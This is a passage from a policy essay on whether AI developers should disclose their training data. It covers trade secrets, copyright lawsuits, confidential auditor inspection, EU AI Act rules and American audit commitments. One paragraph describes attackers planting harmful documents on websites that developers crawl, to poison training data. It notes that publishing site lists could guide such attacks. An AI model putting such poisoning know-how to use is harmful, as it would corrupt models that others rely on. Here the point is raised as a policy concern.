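In its lawsuit, xAI argues that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". This is a good reason to keep some details secret. A rival could save a lot of money by copying a mixture of data that another company had spent years testing. It would gain much less from learning that 1% of the text is in Arabic, a figure that could still help explain a model's cultural default. Some data also belongs to other companies, and Zingg and colleagues point out that these companies are unlikely to agree to its publication.

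Copyright gives developers another reason for secrecy, because a detailed summary can provide evidence for a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues suggest that a developer may rationally break a disclosure law if the penalty is less than what it risks losing in a lawsuit. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. At $2,500 per violation, a developer would have to violate California's law 600,000 times to pay as much. This explains why companies stay silent but does little to justify it, since one purpose of the EU summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights.

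Details about training data can also help attackers. Zingg and colleagues describe attackers who plant harmful documents on websites that developers often crawl. A list of those sites would show attackers where to plant the documents, though it would mainly reveal smaller sites, since attackers can already guess the biggest ones. Publishing the proportion of each language in the data would carry much less risk.

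Supporters of disclosure reply that the public interest outweighs these drawbacks. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that a few large companies control what people can learn about systems that increasingly shape public information. The Open Markets Institute argues that even basic disclosures can help identify bias. A summary that gives proportions may do so, but those published by OpenAI and Anthropic contain little information that would help.

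### Confidential inspection

Most of the companies' objections are to publishing the data, so they apply less to letting auditors or vetted researchers inspect it in confidence. Shen and colleagues cite a similar arrangement in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in which an American court allowed data owners to inspect training data for unauthorized use of their work.

How much access inspectors need depends on the question. According to Shen and colleagues, an auditor who wants to know whether the data represents a population needs a large random sample or the whole collection. If 1% of the documents are in Arabic, a random sample of 10,000 would usually give the share to within 0.2 percentage points:

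1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002

The auditor could publish this figure without revealing any documents. But the sample would almost certainly miss a false date that appears in only a few documents. To find it, researchers would need a search service that reports whether a passage is in the training data. No current law requires one, and Shen and colleagues warn that it would be costly and might reveal how a company trains its models.

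Even full access to the training data would not be enough to determine whether a model is biased. A developer can give extra weight to underrepresented groups during training, so a model trained on unrepresentative data may still treat people fairly. Representative data also does not guarantee fair treatment, so inspectors would need to test the model as well.

The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order changes. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can also restrict a model's access to the European market. Anyone can file a complaint with the office, for example about a summary that names no websites. But according to the Commission's notice, the office will not check whether specific content is in the training data. The public may also never see what the office learns from a company's confidential documents.

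The AI Act deals more directly with biased data in its rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in health care and criminal justice. Their training data must be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Developers must document how they collected and processed the data but do not have to publish it. The AI Omnibus delayed these rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

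Newer American measures rely on auditors and mainly address risks other than hallucination, bias and toxic output. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due in January. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Like similar laws in California and New York, the Illinois law focuses on safety plans and serious incidents. An auditor could find that a company follows its safety plan without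 examining how its model answers questions in Arabic.
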